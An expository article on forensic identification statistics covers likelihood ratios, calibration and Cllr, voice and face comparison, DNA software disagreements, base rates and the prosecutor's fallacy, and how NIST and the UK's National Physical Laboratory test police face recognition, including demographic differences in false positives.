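
An examiner can build the different-person curve by comparing the suspect's photograph with photographs of many other people. If the suspect has a common type of face, these scores will be high and the ratio will fall. The examiner can instead compare the probe with the photographs of other people, or compare those photographs with each other. The last option gives general curves that can be used in many cases, but they contain nothing specific to the suspect and so, according to the review, are harder to defend in court.

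Examiners would ideally build the same-person curve from new pictures of the suspect, taken with the camera that recorded the crime. They rarely can, because the suspect may be unavailable or may have aged, and a recording session takes time and money. They usually have to use general data from other people instead.

The choice between general and suspect-specific data can change the result. In one experiment described in the review, researchers took 36 photographs of each of five people and degraded half of the photographs to imitate CCTV. They then converted the ratios to a verbal scale, which assigns a phrase to each range of values. The two kinds of data led to the same phrase in 59.2% of cases on average, but in only 28.5% for two of the five people. Five people are too few to show how often the choice changes the phrase, and artificially degraded portraits may not give the same results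 as real CCTV images.

Some laboratories report only the phrase, without a number. If the examiner chose the phrase without any test data, it is only the examiner's opinion, placed on a scale. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a paper on voice evidence, accepts a phrase alone where the data cannot support a number, provided that the examiner explains the reasoning, the evidence behind it and the uncertainty.

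### Three calibration methods

Calibration turns raw similarity scores into likelihood ratios that people can interpret literally. If a tester runs equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs through a well-calibrated system, a ratio of 20 will come up 20 times as often among the same-person pairs.

The most direct method is to estimate the two densities, as in the example above, but the different-person density is hard to estimate at high scores because few different-person pairs reach them. Suppose the examiner has 1,000 such pairs and counts scores in a window 0.05 wide around 0.70. A density of 0.04 then corresponds to only two pairs (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04). If one pair had fallen in the window by chance, the ratio would be 40, and if four had, it would be 10. For the portrait density of 0.002, the examiner would need 10,000 pairs to expect even one in the window.

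Logistic regression avoids relying on a handful of scores by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio rises in a straight line with the score:

ln(LR) = a + b × score

All the test pairs together then determine just two numbers, a and b. Morrison gives an example in which same-person scores follow a bell curve around 6 and different-person scores a bell curve around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing one bell curve by the other and taking logarithms gives

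ln(LR) = [(score − 3)² − (score − 6)²] ÷ 2 = −13.5 + 3 × score

A score of 4.5, halfway between the two averages, gives a ratio of 1. A score of 6 gives about 90, and a score of 8 gives about 36,000. When there are only a few hundred test pairs, the last figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the line stays straight. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore add a correction that pulls ratios towards 1 when data are scarce.

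The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) assumes only that a higher score never means weaker evidence. Suppose six test pairs, ranked from the lowest score to the highest, are different, different, same, different, same, same. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the algorithm pools them and gives both a likelihood ratio of 1. The two lowest pairs get a ratio of 0 and the two highest get infinity, but six comparisons cannot justify infinitely strong evidence. Researchers can add artificial data points to keep the ratios finite. According to the review, this is one more thing to defend in court, and logistic regression does not have the problem.

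One set of curves may not suit every image, whichever method an examiner uses. *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* (2022) compared a simple calibration of face scores with one that used a quality score and one that used image features. Both alternatives did better than the simple one on three public face datasets.

### Cllr and the cost of a confident error

A system that outputs likelihood ratios does not say "match" or "no match", so testers cannot simply count its errors. The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

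Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

Each test pair has a cost that depends on the ratio and the right answer:

| Ratio the system gives | Cost if the images show one person | Cost if they show different people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000014 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 9.97 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
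| 1/1,000 | 9.97 | 0.0014 |

A system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1 provides no information and has a Cllr of 1. A perfect system would have a Cllr of 0. A Cllr above 1 means that the ratios are, on average, more misleading than no evidence.

A single ratio that strongly favors the wrong conclusion can dominate Cllr. In a test with 100 same-person pairs, all with a ratio of 1,000, and 100 different-person pairs, all with a ratio of 1/1,000, Cllr is 0.0014. If one of the different-person pairs gets a ratio of 1,000,000 instead, Cllr rises to 0.10, about 70 times as high.

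The total penalty is lowest when the reported ratio matches the data, which discourages both exaggeration and understatement. In the CCTV example, where the correct ratio is 20, a test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs would have about 20 same-person pairs at that score for every different-person pair. Reporting 20 for all 21 pairs gives a total penalty of 5.8. Reporting 1,000 slightly lowers the penalty on each same-person pair, but the penalty on the different-person pair rises to 9.97 and the total to 10.0. Reporting 5 gives a total of 7.8.

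It is less clear what counts as a good Cllr between 0 and 1. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated or partly automated systems, 80 of which reported a Cllr. For the best system on each set of test data, values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for voices and from 0.12 to 1.662 for faces. These ranges probably reflect the difficulty of the test material as much as the quality of the systems, so a vendor's Cllr of 0.1 on passport photographs is a poor guide to its system's performance on CCTV images. Cllr also gives equal weight to misleading evidence against an innocent person and misleading evidence in favour of a guilty one, so someone deciding on an arrest may want to see the two halves of the formula separately.

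### Can anyone measure calibration on its own?

Cllr can be high because the system is poor at telling people apart or because its likelihood ratios are too large or too small. Many researchers separate the two causes by recalibrating the test results with PAV and calculating Cllr again. They attribute the new, lower value to poor discrimination and the difference between the two values to poor calibration. In van Lierop and colleagues' review, 45 of the 80 publications that reported a Cllr also reported the recalibrated value.

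Morrison argues that, for a system that is already well calibrated, the difference mostly measures sampling noise. PAV is flexible enough to fit the chance features of a test set, and researchers then evaluate it on that same set. He demonstrated this by simulating scores from known distributions, running 10,000 tests with 50 same-person and 1,225 different-person scores each. Perfect knowledge of the distributions would give a Cllr of 0.240. Systems calibrated by logistic regression had values close to this, but after PAV the values were usually well below it, which is better than perfect knowledge allows. The supposed calibration error was therefore largely an artefact.

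He concludes that courts do not need a separate measure of calibration and should ask whether the examiner used a suitable method and suitable data. In one case he describes, the speakers had West Yorkshire accents and the disputed recordings came from a hidden microphone in a noisy car. The system's calibration data were high-quality recordings of people with standard southern English accents. If the examiner had also chosen test data of that kind, every performance measure would have been misleading, and none would have shown the mistake.

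Morrison's argument is convincing for the small datasets that examiners usually have. It applies less well to a face recognition vendor with millions of test pairs, because the noise shrinks as the data grow. It also does not cover software that nobody has calibrated, as Morrison says. In both cases, a large difference after recalibration would be a real warning.

### The consensus on voice comparison

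Voice examiners have gone further than most in agreeing how to test such systems. The consensus came out of a two-day meeting in 2019 with 12 participants, including researchers, forensic practitioners and people with a legal perspective, followed by about a year of redrafting. It covers systems that produce numerical likelihood ratios for use in court. Morrison and colleagues recommend that the examiner:

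- tell the court which two explanations the ratio compares, what the relevant population is and what condition the recordings are in;
- calibrate and test the system on recordings that reflect the case, with one recording in each test pair like the disputed one and the other like the suspect's;
- keep the speakers in the test separate from those used to train or calibrate the system;
- explain why the data are similar enough to the case, and admit that this is a subjective judgement;
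- report Cllr and a Tippett plot, a graph of all the ratios from the test.

The examiner should stop if no suitable data exist or if the test shows that the system is poorly calibrated. The examiner should also compare the final ratio with the ratios from the test. If those ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case gives 10,000, there is probably a problem, such as test recordings that do not represent the speaker's population.

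Surprisingly, Morrison and colleagues recommend treating any well-calibrated system with a Cllr below 1 as good enough. They reason that a weak system gives likelihood ratios close to 1, and that several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. This makes sense if the court hears the ratio. It would be dangerous if an arresting officer saw only the word "match", because ratios of 3 and 30,000 would then look the same. Their consensus excludes investigative use, so they do not claim that a Cllr just below 1 is enough to justify an arrest.

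A weak system may still be better than a human listener. In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts Part III*, Bali reports a result from the first part of the same research, which compared a voice system with individual listeners on 31 same-speaker and 30 different-speaker pairs of recordings. One recording in each pair imitated a noisy landline call and the other an interview in an echoing room, and each lasted about 15 seconds. Every listener had a worse Cllr than the system.

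A likelihood ratio also compares only the two explanations the examiner chose. If a criminal has cloned the suspect's voice with software, the recording comes neither from the suspect nor from another human speaker. A high ratio may correctly show that the voice sounds like the suspect's and still implicate the wrong person. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) looked at this problem with two of the three examiners who routinely compared voices for the Czech police.

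### Faces on CCTV

Ribeiro and colleagues followed the voice consensus when they measured how well face software works on CCTV images. Their main collection, SCface, has a good frontal photograph of each of 130 people, plus pictures from five surveillance cameras at three distances. They calculated Cllr first for single CCTV images and then for averages of the vectors (lists of numbers that represent a face) from several images of the same person.

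| Distance from the camera | Cllr, single images | Cllr, averaged images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 m | 0.545 | 0.327 |
| 2.6 m | 0.143 | 0.069 |
| 1.0 m | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| All distances together | 0.217 | 0.0005 |

With single images, moving the person from 1 metre to 4.2 metres from the camera raised Cllr almost thirteenfold. Averaging images lowered Cllr for the poorer images but raised it at 1 metre. With only 130 people, a few pairs with badly wrong likelihood ratios could account for the increase. On a second collection filmed outdoors, Cllr was 0.237 for single images and 0.184 after averaging the images from each encounter with the camera.

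These averages can conceal misleading ratios for individual people. For one person in SCface, Ribeiro and colleagues compared 15 single CCTV images with the good photograph. Twelve of the 15 ratios wrongly supported the conclusion that the images showed different people, two of them by factors of more than 100. Averaging the five images from each distance gave ratios of about 3, 74 and 1,800, all correctly supporting the conclusion that the images showed the same person. The examiner cannot simply multiply the ratios from five frames, because frames of the same face are not independent evidence.

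SCface is easier than much real casework because it has pictures from five cameras at each distance, whereas an investigator often has video from only one. The same study also used two social media collections, in which the scores for supposedly matching pairs had an unexpected second peak. A manual check showed that many photographs were labelled with the wrong person's name. Automatic cleaning removed the second peak, but such cleaning can also remove a system's real errors from the data. The researchers checked that the images had not become easier to recognise.

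*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested eight face recognition systems and found demographic differences that an overall Cllr hides. On CCTV and video, all eight wrongly matched strangers more often when the faces were South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean than when they were European. A single calibration for everyone therefore overstated the evidence against people in the first three groups and understated it against Europeans. On passport photographs, the differences were negligible.

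The test faces were mostly synthetic. Real photographs confirmed the direction of the bias, but its size depended on image quality and on the program that generated the faces. An adjustment that needs no ethnic labels roughly halved the differences between groups at CCTV quality. The study recommends reporting Cllr separately for each group and type of image, which seems the least a police force should ask for. It also found that calibration on synthetic CCTV stills, combined with a similar adjustment, worked almost as well on SCface as calibration on SCface's own images. If other researchers confirm this, laboratories will be able to work around the shortage of realistic data.

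Some of this research is now used in casework. The Netherlands Forensic Institute announced in *Computer assists NFI experts in comparing faces in photographs* (2022) that its experts had begun using face comparison software alongside their own judgement. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the experts interpret the score and reassess in each case whether the software is suitable. In the United States, the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), part of a manual for federal judges, describes face recognition output as a source of investigative leads and says that courts had not yet admitted it as identification evidence at trial.

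Research on likelihood ratios is mostly about their use at trial, but arrests happen earlier. *Automated face recognition in forensic science* proposes giving investigators a preliminary ratio and an estimate of how much it might change with better data. An arrest should not rest on a rough ratio alone, but an officer who learns that a blurred still gives a ratio of only 20 is better informed than one who sees only a name at the top of a list.

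### Two programs, one DNA sample

DNA software already produces likelihood ratios for criminal cases. The New York murder prosecution of Oral Hillary, which PCAST discussed, shows how far two programs can disagree. Police suspected Hillary of strangling the young son of a woman he had dated. No physical evidence linked him to the scene. Analysts found a mixture of DNA under the boy's fingernail that was too complex for humans to interpret.

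In 2013 police sent the data to the company that makes the program TrueAllele. In 2014 the company reported "no statistical support for a match" with Hillary, and its chief executive later said that the ratio pointed towards excluding him. A year after the TrueAllele result, a new district attorney had the same data analysed with a competing program, STRmix, and got a ratio of 300,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and Hillary was acquitted in 2016.

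The ratio means that the DNA data were 300,000 times more probable if Hillary had contributed DNA than if a random person had. The National Academies instead present it as a comparison of how likely Hillary and a random person were to have contributed DNA, which is a common mistake.

Courts had accepted both programs in other cases, and the acquittal does not establish whose DNA was under the fingernail. Two well-calibrated programs can give different ratios for the same sample because they may use different information from it. But if a program is well calibrated, people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 300,000 or more at most once in 300,000 tests. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 900,000 independent tests on similar samples without a single such result. A large ratio can therefore depend heavily on a model's assumptions, even when the program has passed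 every practical test. Outsiders might at least have used Cllr to compare the programs on common samples, but none of the DNA publications that van Lierop and colleagues reviewed had reported it.

### Should a ratio carry its own interval?

Researchers disagree about whether a likelihood ratio should have a margin of error, like the one a laboratory can state for a blood alcohol measurement.

Opponents of reporting an interval around a likelihood ratio argue that a pair of images has no true ratio, unlike a blood sample, which has a true alcohol concentration. The National Academies quote two statisticians, Christopher Steele and David Balding, who make this argument about DNA software. Steele and Balding say a ratio expresses our uncertainty about an unknown event and depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Opponents add that the examiner should already have allowed for limited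 data when calculating the ratio, so an interval would count the same uncertainty twice, and a jury would not know which number in it to use.

Supporters reply that a single number doesn't show how much data it depends on. In the CCTV example, the ratio of 20 might come from the scores of two strangers or of 2,000, and the reader could not tell which. Another sample of faces from the same population would give a different ratio, as would another reasonable model.

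The opponents are probably right that a decision-maker needs one number, and pulling the ratio towards 1 when data are scarce is a sensible way to allow for sampling error. But neither that adjustment nor an interval calculated within one model accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong. STRmix could have put a narrow interval around 300,000 even though TrueAllele found no support for a match. It would be more informative to report one cautious ratio, the number of test pairs with scores close to the one in the case, and the ratios that other reasonable models and data give.

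## How often is a reported match wrong?

When the person sought is rarely among the people searched or scanned (a low base rate), most matches can be wrong even if the system seldom makes an error. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore does not mean that 1 match in 10,000 is wrong.

Suppose police cameras scan 1,000,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are on a watchlist. The system finds 90 of the 100. Its FPIR is 1 in 10,000, so it also raises about 100 false alerts among the other 999,900 people. The police get about 190 alerts, and 53% of them are wrong.

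Someone whom an officer has just stopped needs to know the 53%, not the FPIR. This share changes with the number of wanted people in the crowd:

| Wanted people among 1,000,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

British Transport Police had a result like the bottom row when they scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the cameras produced one alert, which was false. The false positive rate was about 0.0003%, but 100% of alerts were wrong. The same arithmetic applies to an army that screens a whole population for militants.

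Police forces tend to publish the smaller number. Western Australia's police put the error rate of a five-month camera trial at 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. They divided nine incorrect alerts by 1,380,882 scanned faces, a method that Civil Liberties Australia disputes. The trial also led to 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate alert and there were no other alerts, about 3% of alerts were wrong, which is far lower than 53% but nearly 5,000 times the published rate.

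Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) is more useful because it lists the alerts from each deployment. On 12 December 2025, cameras in the city centre scanned 40,766 faces and raised 15 alerts. The police confirmed 13 as correct and listed the other two as "true" but unconfirmed, so between 0% and 13% of that day's alerts were wrong.

### Bayes' rule

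Bayes' rule gives the general calculation, and it is simplest with odds instead of probabilities. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance of being right for every four of being wrong, or a probability of 20%. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior odds are the odds that the match is right after the comparison.

In the camera example, the prior odds that a passer-by is wanted are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. The system flags 90% of wanted people and 0.01% of others, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.9 to 1, or 90 correct alerts for every 100 false ones, as before.

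The rule also applies to a single comparison. Suppose an examiner compares a suspect's photograph with a CCTV still of a robbery and reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Police have no other evidence, and 100,000 other men could just as easily have been the robber. The ratio is strong evidence, but roughly 100 of those men would match the still about as well. The prior odds of 1 to 100,000 become posterior odds of 1 to 100, so there is still about a 99% chance that the suspect is the wrong man.

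If the robber must have been one of ten employees with a key, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The same ratio then gives odds of 111 to 1 that the match is correct, so the chance of error falls below 1%.

### Swapping the two rates

People easily confuse the chance that records from two different people will match with the chance that matching records come from two different people. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. Even the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, made this mistake in *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022).

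The article correctly gives the 2011 fingerprint study's false positive rate as 0.1% and its false negative rate as 7.5%. It then wrongly says that examiners erred in 1 of every 1,000 decisions that two prints had the same source (identifications) and in nearly 8 of every 100 decisions that they had different sources (exclusions). The original paper, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, reports those shares separately. It found that 99.8% of identifications were right, so about 2 in 1,000 were wrong, but only 88.9% of exclusions were right, so about 11 in 100 were wrong.

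The error rate for exclusions depends on the denominator. Examiners made 450 false exclusions, which is 7.5% of the roughly 6,000 comparisons of prints from the same finger but 11% of the roughly 4,070 exclusions.

The agency's mistake about identifications looks harmless because 59% of the comparisons in the test involved prints from the same finger. If only 1 comparison in 100 did, the same error rates would make about 19% of identifications wrong. At 1 in 1,000, about 70% would be wrong. According to the original paper, the proportion of same-finger comparisons varies a great deal in real work, and is much higher when police already have a suspect than when a database search has supplied the candidates.

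### Why a bigger gallery produces more false matches

Multiplying the false match rate by the number of people in the gallery gives only a rough FPIR, and the result is too high for large galleries. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a more exact formula for software that compares the probe with each of N people in turn:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

If a system makes one false match per million comparisons and the gallery holds a million people, the chance that a search for someone who is not there returns at least one false match is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Such searches produce one false match on average, but some produce several and 37% produce none. With ten million people in the gallery, almost every such search would return at least one false match.

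A large gallery therefore needs an extremely strict threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, give the example of a gallery of 12 million people. To keep false positives to 1 search in 400, the software could make no more than about one false match in 5 billion comparisons.

The make-up of the gallery also matters, because people are more often mistaken for others of their own sex, age and ethnic background. If a gallery has 900,000 people from one group and 100,000 from another, and false matches occur only within a group, at 1 per million comparisons, the FPIR is 59% for the larger group and 9.5% for the smaller one. This difference arises even though the false match rate per comparison is the same within both groups. A group that police search for more often will also have more false matches in total.

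The formula does not fit every product. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and some adjust their scores to keep the FPIR constant as the gallery grows. A vendor may therefore be right that its false positives do not increase with gallery size, but it should show this with tests on galleries as large as its customers use.

### The best match may be a stranger

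A search without a threshold always returns a top candidate, even when the person sought isn't in the gallery. The relevant base rate is therefore how often that person is in the gallery, which investigators usually don't know.

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* tested whether agreement between programs could show if a person was in the gallery. The researchers trained ten versions of one face recognition program from different starting points. They expected the versions to return the same name when the person was in the gallery and different names otherwise. With very blurred probes and a gallery of 12,500 people, all ten returned the same name for 33% of the people who were in the gallery and 1.6% of those who were not.

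Unanimity is a useful signal, but interpreting it still requires a base rate, which is the share of searches that are for someone in the gallery. If that share is half, about 5% of the unanimous answers come from searches where the right person was absent, and all of those answers are wrong. The figure rises to 30% if the share is 1 in 10, and to 83% if it is 1 in 100.

A search also finds the strangers whom people are most likely to mistake for the right person. The FBI wrongly accused Brandon Mayfield partly because its fingerprint database was large enough to contain an unusually close match from the wrong person. In the FBI's 2022 test with an even larger database, examiners' false identifications did not rise, so trained people may be able to cope with closer look-alikes, though eyewitnesses may not.

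In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues studied what happens when police put the top result of a face search in a photo lineup. They had 104 students learn a man's face from photographs and then look for him among six pictures. Most of the lineups did not include him but did include the stranger whom a face search had ranked first.

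| People shown in the lineup | Similarity score of the top-ranked stranger | How often students picked him |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger from a gallery of 500 images | 0.18 | 8% |
| Stranger from a gallery of 5,000 images | 0.25 | 9% |
| Stranger from a gallery of 24,000 images | 0.41 | 20% |

When the right man was in the lineup, students picked him about 55% of the time. Dividing that by how often they picked the innocent stranger gives a witness's choice a likelihood ratio of about 7 (55 ÷ 8) with the smallest gallery and less than 3 (55 ÷ 20) with the largest. The witness adds little to the search result because the software has already selected the stranger for looking like the culprit.

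The experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men, and its participants were students studying photographs, not witnesses to a crime. Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries made students more confident in their wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Confidence was higher with 24,000 images than with 5,000, but not significantly higher than with 500. Police galleries can be far larger. One search that led to a wrongful arrest in Michigan covered 49 million photographs.

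### Does finding a suspect by search weaken the evidence?

*The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* describes a disagreement among statisticians in the 1990s about DNA matches found by searching a database. Balding and Donnelly argued that such a match is slightly stronger evidence than a match with someone police already suspected, while Stockmarr argued that it is weaker.

A worked example shows how both sides can reach the same answer. Suppose 1 person in a million has the DNA profile found in a bloodstain, any of 10 million people could have left it, and a database of 100,000 of those people contains exactly one match.

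- One approach asks whether this man left the blood. The likelihood ratio is slightly over 1,000,000 and the prior odds are about 1 to 10 million.
- The other asks whether anyone in the database left it. The likelihood ratio is only 10, because a database of 100,000 has about a 1 in 10 chance of containing a coincidental match, but the prior odds are 1 to 99.

Both give posterior odds of about 1 to 9.9. If police had tested only this man, the odds would have been about 1 to 10. The search makes the case against him very slightly stronger because it rules out the other 99,999 people in the database. Someone who hears "one in a million" may forget that about ten other people are likely to have the same profile. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* recommends focusing on the posterior odds for this reason.

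### Hidden comparisons

An examiner who reports one match may have made many comparisons to find it. In *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) give the example of deciding whether a tool cut a wire. A 2 mm wire fits at 7.5 separate positions along a 15 mm blade, and the blade has two sides, so the examiner makes at least 15 comparisons. They estimate an error rate of 2% per comparison from studies of bullets and similar marks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%.

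Software that slides one scan along the other makes about 40,000 comparisons for the same wire. The comparisons overlap too much for the formula to apply, but they still make a coincidental match more likely. A coincidental match is also more likely when an investigator searches with several frames of a video, or tries one gallery after another until a plausible face appears.

Vanderplas and colleagues want examiners to disclose how many database items they searched, how many results came back and how many they examined. In their example, an examiner searches 1,000 entries, asks for the 20 closest and inspects five. A report that mentions only the final match would omit all three numbers.

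### Who chooses the prior?

Investigators rarely know the prior odds. DNA analysts in paternity cases often assume that the man is as likely to be the father as not, which turns a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 into a 99.9999% probability of paternity. Thompson, Vuille and colleagues (2013) point out in *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments* that analysts using this assumption would give an infertile cosmonaut who was in space at the time of conception the same starting probability as any other man. US courts have generally rejected the assumption in criminal cases, where a 50% starting chance of guilt conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

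An expert who instead estimates the prior from the other evidence is doing the jury's job, and jurors may count that evidence twice. Thompson and colleagues therefore want expert witnesses to report only the strength of their own evidence, but they make an exception for people who have to decide the whole question, such as a coroner ruling on a cause of death. A police officer deciding whether to make an arrest is in much the same position. An officer who treats a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as near certainty has in effect assumed even prior odds, probably without noticing.

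The best reply to the objection is that a report can show the result for several priors. DNA-View's *"Converting" a likelihood ratio to a probability* suggests giving a court such a chart and letting it choose the relevant line. *Why the effect of prior odds should accompany the likelihood ratio* (2004) likewise argues that an expert should not report a single number without discussing its effect. For a face comparison, the table might give the chance that the match is wrong:

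| Prior odds that this is the right person | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 | Likelihood ratio 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 to 100 | 83% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 99.8% | 91% | 1% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 99.998% | 99.9% | 50% |

An officer who wants to make an arrest could still pick whichever row supports it. Writing down the prior, with reasons, before seeing the search result would help. Camera deployments need less guesswork, because a police force that records what happened after every alert can estimate the share of wrong alerts directly, at least for similar places and watchlists.

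## How well do published test results predict errors in police use?

A police force that has never used a face search system has no alerts of its own to count, so it has to rely on others' tests. The best known is NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's results that their software used a high-performing algorithm, but commissioned further tests to find out how it would perform in their own operations.

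### How NIST tests face search

Developers, most of them companies, send NIST a prototype as sealed code. NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see. Entry is free, and a good result does not count as certification. Neurotechnology, one of the developers, reports on its page *FRVT 1:N Identification* that 93 developers had made 341 submissions by March 2023.

NIST's largest test searches frontal mugshots against a gallery of 12 million people. Another uses a gallery of 3 million to test photographs taken many years apart. Other tests compare mugshots with webcam or profile pictures, and visa portraits with pictures from border desks and unattended kiosks.

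NIST sets each program's threshold to give a chosen FPIR, such as 0.3%, and reports the miss rate (FNIR) at that threshold.

NIST also publishes a miss rate with no threshold, which depends only on how high the right person ranks. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) recommends this rate for police investigations, where a human reviews the candidates. It makes systems look more accurate than the rate with a threshold does, because it ignores searches for people who are not in the database.

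In February 2023, the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of faces in the 12-million mugshot test, missing about 1 in 800, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in every mugshot test and that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. The announcement gives no miss rates, so a buyer can't tell whether errors fell from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

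Rankings also depend on which images are used to compare vendors. The American developer ROC (2024) pointed out that only two vendors were in the top ten on every benchmark. One of the two had the second-lowest average error but appeared fifth on NIST's leaderboard for one-to-one comparison, because the table sorts by results on visa and border photographs by default.

NIST's recent assessment of the best software is very positive. In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) described adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching it with ten algorithms. The searches ranked him first, with a high score, even from a picture in full profile and from a driving licence photograph taken 17 years later. The algorithms did worse on a few harder pictures. For one, only one algorithm found him, and it ranked him 15th.

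One man's photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but Grother concluded more generally that face search "will succeed 100% of the time" if the software is a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, and the probe image has not been manipulated and has only limited quality problems. He added caveats, including for twins, covered faces and demographic differences.

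### What the test leaves out

An investigator with a CCTV still may not meet any of the five conditions. The police force also makes several choices that change the error rate:

- **The threshold.** Police often take it from the developer, who may have set it using photographs of a different population.
- **The gallery.** It may differ from NIST's in size and make-up, which both affect the false positive rate.
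- **The probe.** NIST warned in 2020 that its low error rates depended on excellent, cooperative mugshots. A year later, NIST (2021) removed some images that did not belong in its test sets, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls. Every algorithm's miss rate fell. Removing them was reasonable, but police do have to search with bad pictures, and an officer may have edited the picture first.
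- **The version.** The police may be using software that is years older than the prototype in the latest results.
- **The officer's choice.** NIST (2018) put human review outside the scope of its test, so its figures do not cover an officer who picks the wrong face from a list.

Results can depend heavily on the software version. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Programs from 2024 and 2025 gave them similarity scores that fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of strangers would reach. A program from 2014 gave them a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would reach, so that score hardly distinguished them from photographs of two different people.

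### Testing Britain's police database

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, has run tests closer to police use. It tested NEC's software for the Metropolitan and South Wales police, including its use with live street cameras. It later tested another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, with the same method and images, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*.

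The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the laboratory's test of the software used to search the Police National Database, through which British forces share records. The software was version 5.5 of a program from the company Cognitec. The database holds over 16.5 million facial images, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Officers search it after a crime with stills from CCTV, phones or social media.

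NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. Each volunteer had posed for custody-style pictures and ordinary phone and camera pictures, and nearly all had taken selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). NPL ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

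Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. On good photographs of people in the gallery, even this old program was nearly perfect for every group. The differences appeared when NPL applied a threshold and searched for people who were absent:

| Threshold | FNIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
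|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for White people. At 0.70 it was only about four times as high, although far more Black people were affected. "140 times more likely" therefore means little without a threshold. The ratio is also imprecise, because the White rate of 0.04% seems to come from about one search. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be between 5% and 15%.

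A strict threshold removes the false positives but creates a gap between racial groups in missed matches. At 0.90, the software missed the correct match in 13% of searches for Black people, 9% for White people and 2% for Asian people. In a criminal investigation, a miss may benefit the person in the picture, while a false positive affects someone else whose photograph is in the database. NPL gives the example of that person becoming a potential suspect.

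The test was easier than casework in several ways. The pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. For 28 probes with odd results, staff could mark the eyes by hand and search again, which a busy officer might not do. NPL also left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, and it did not test the officers who review the candidates.

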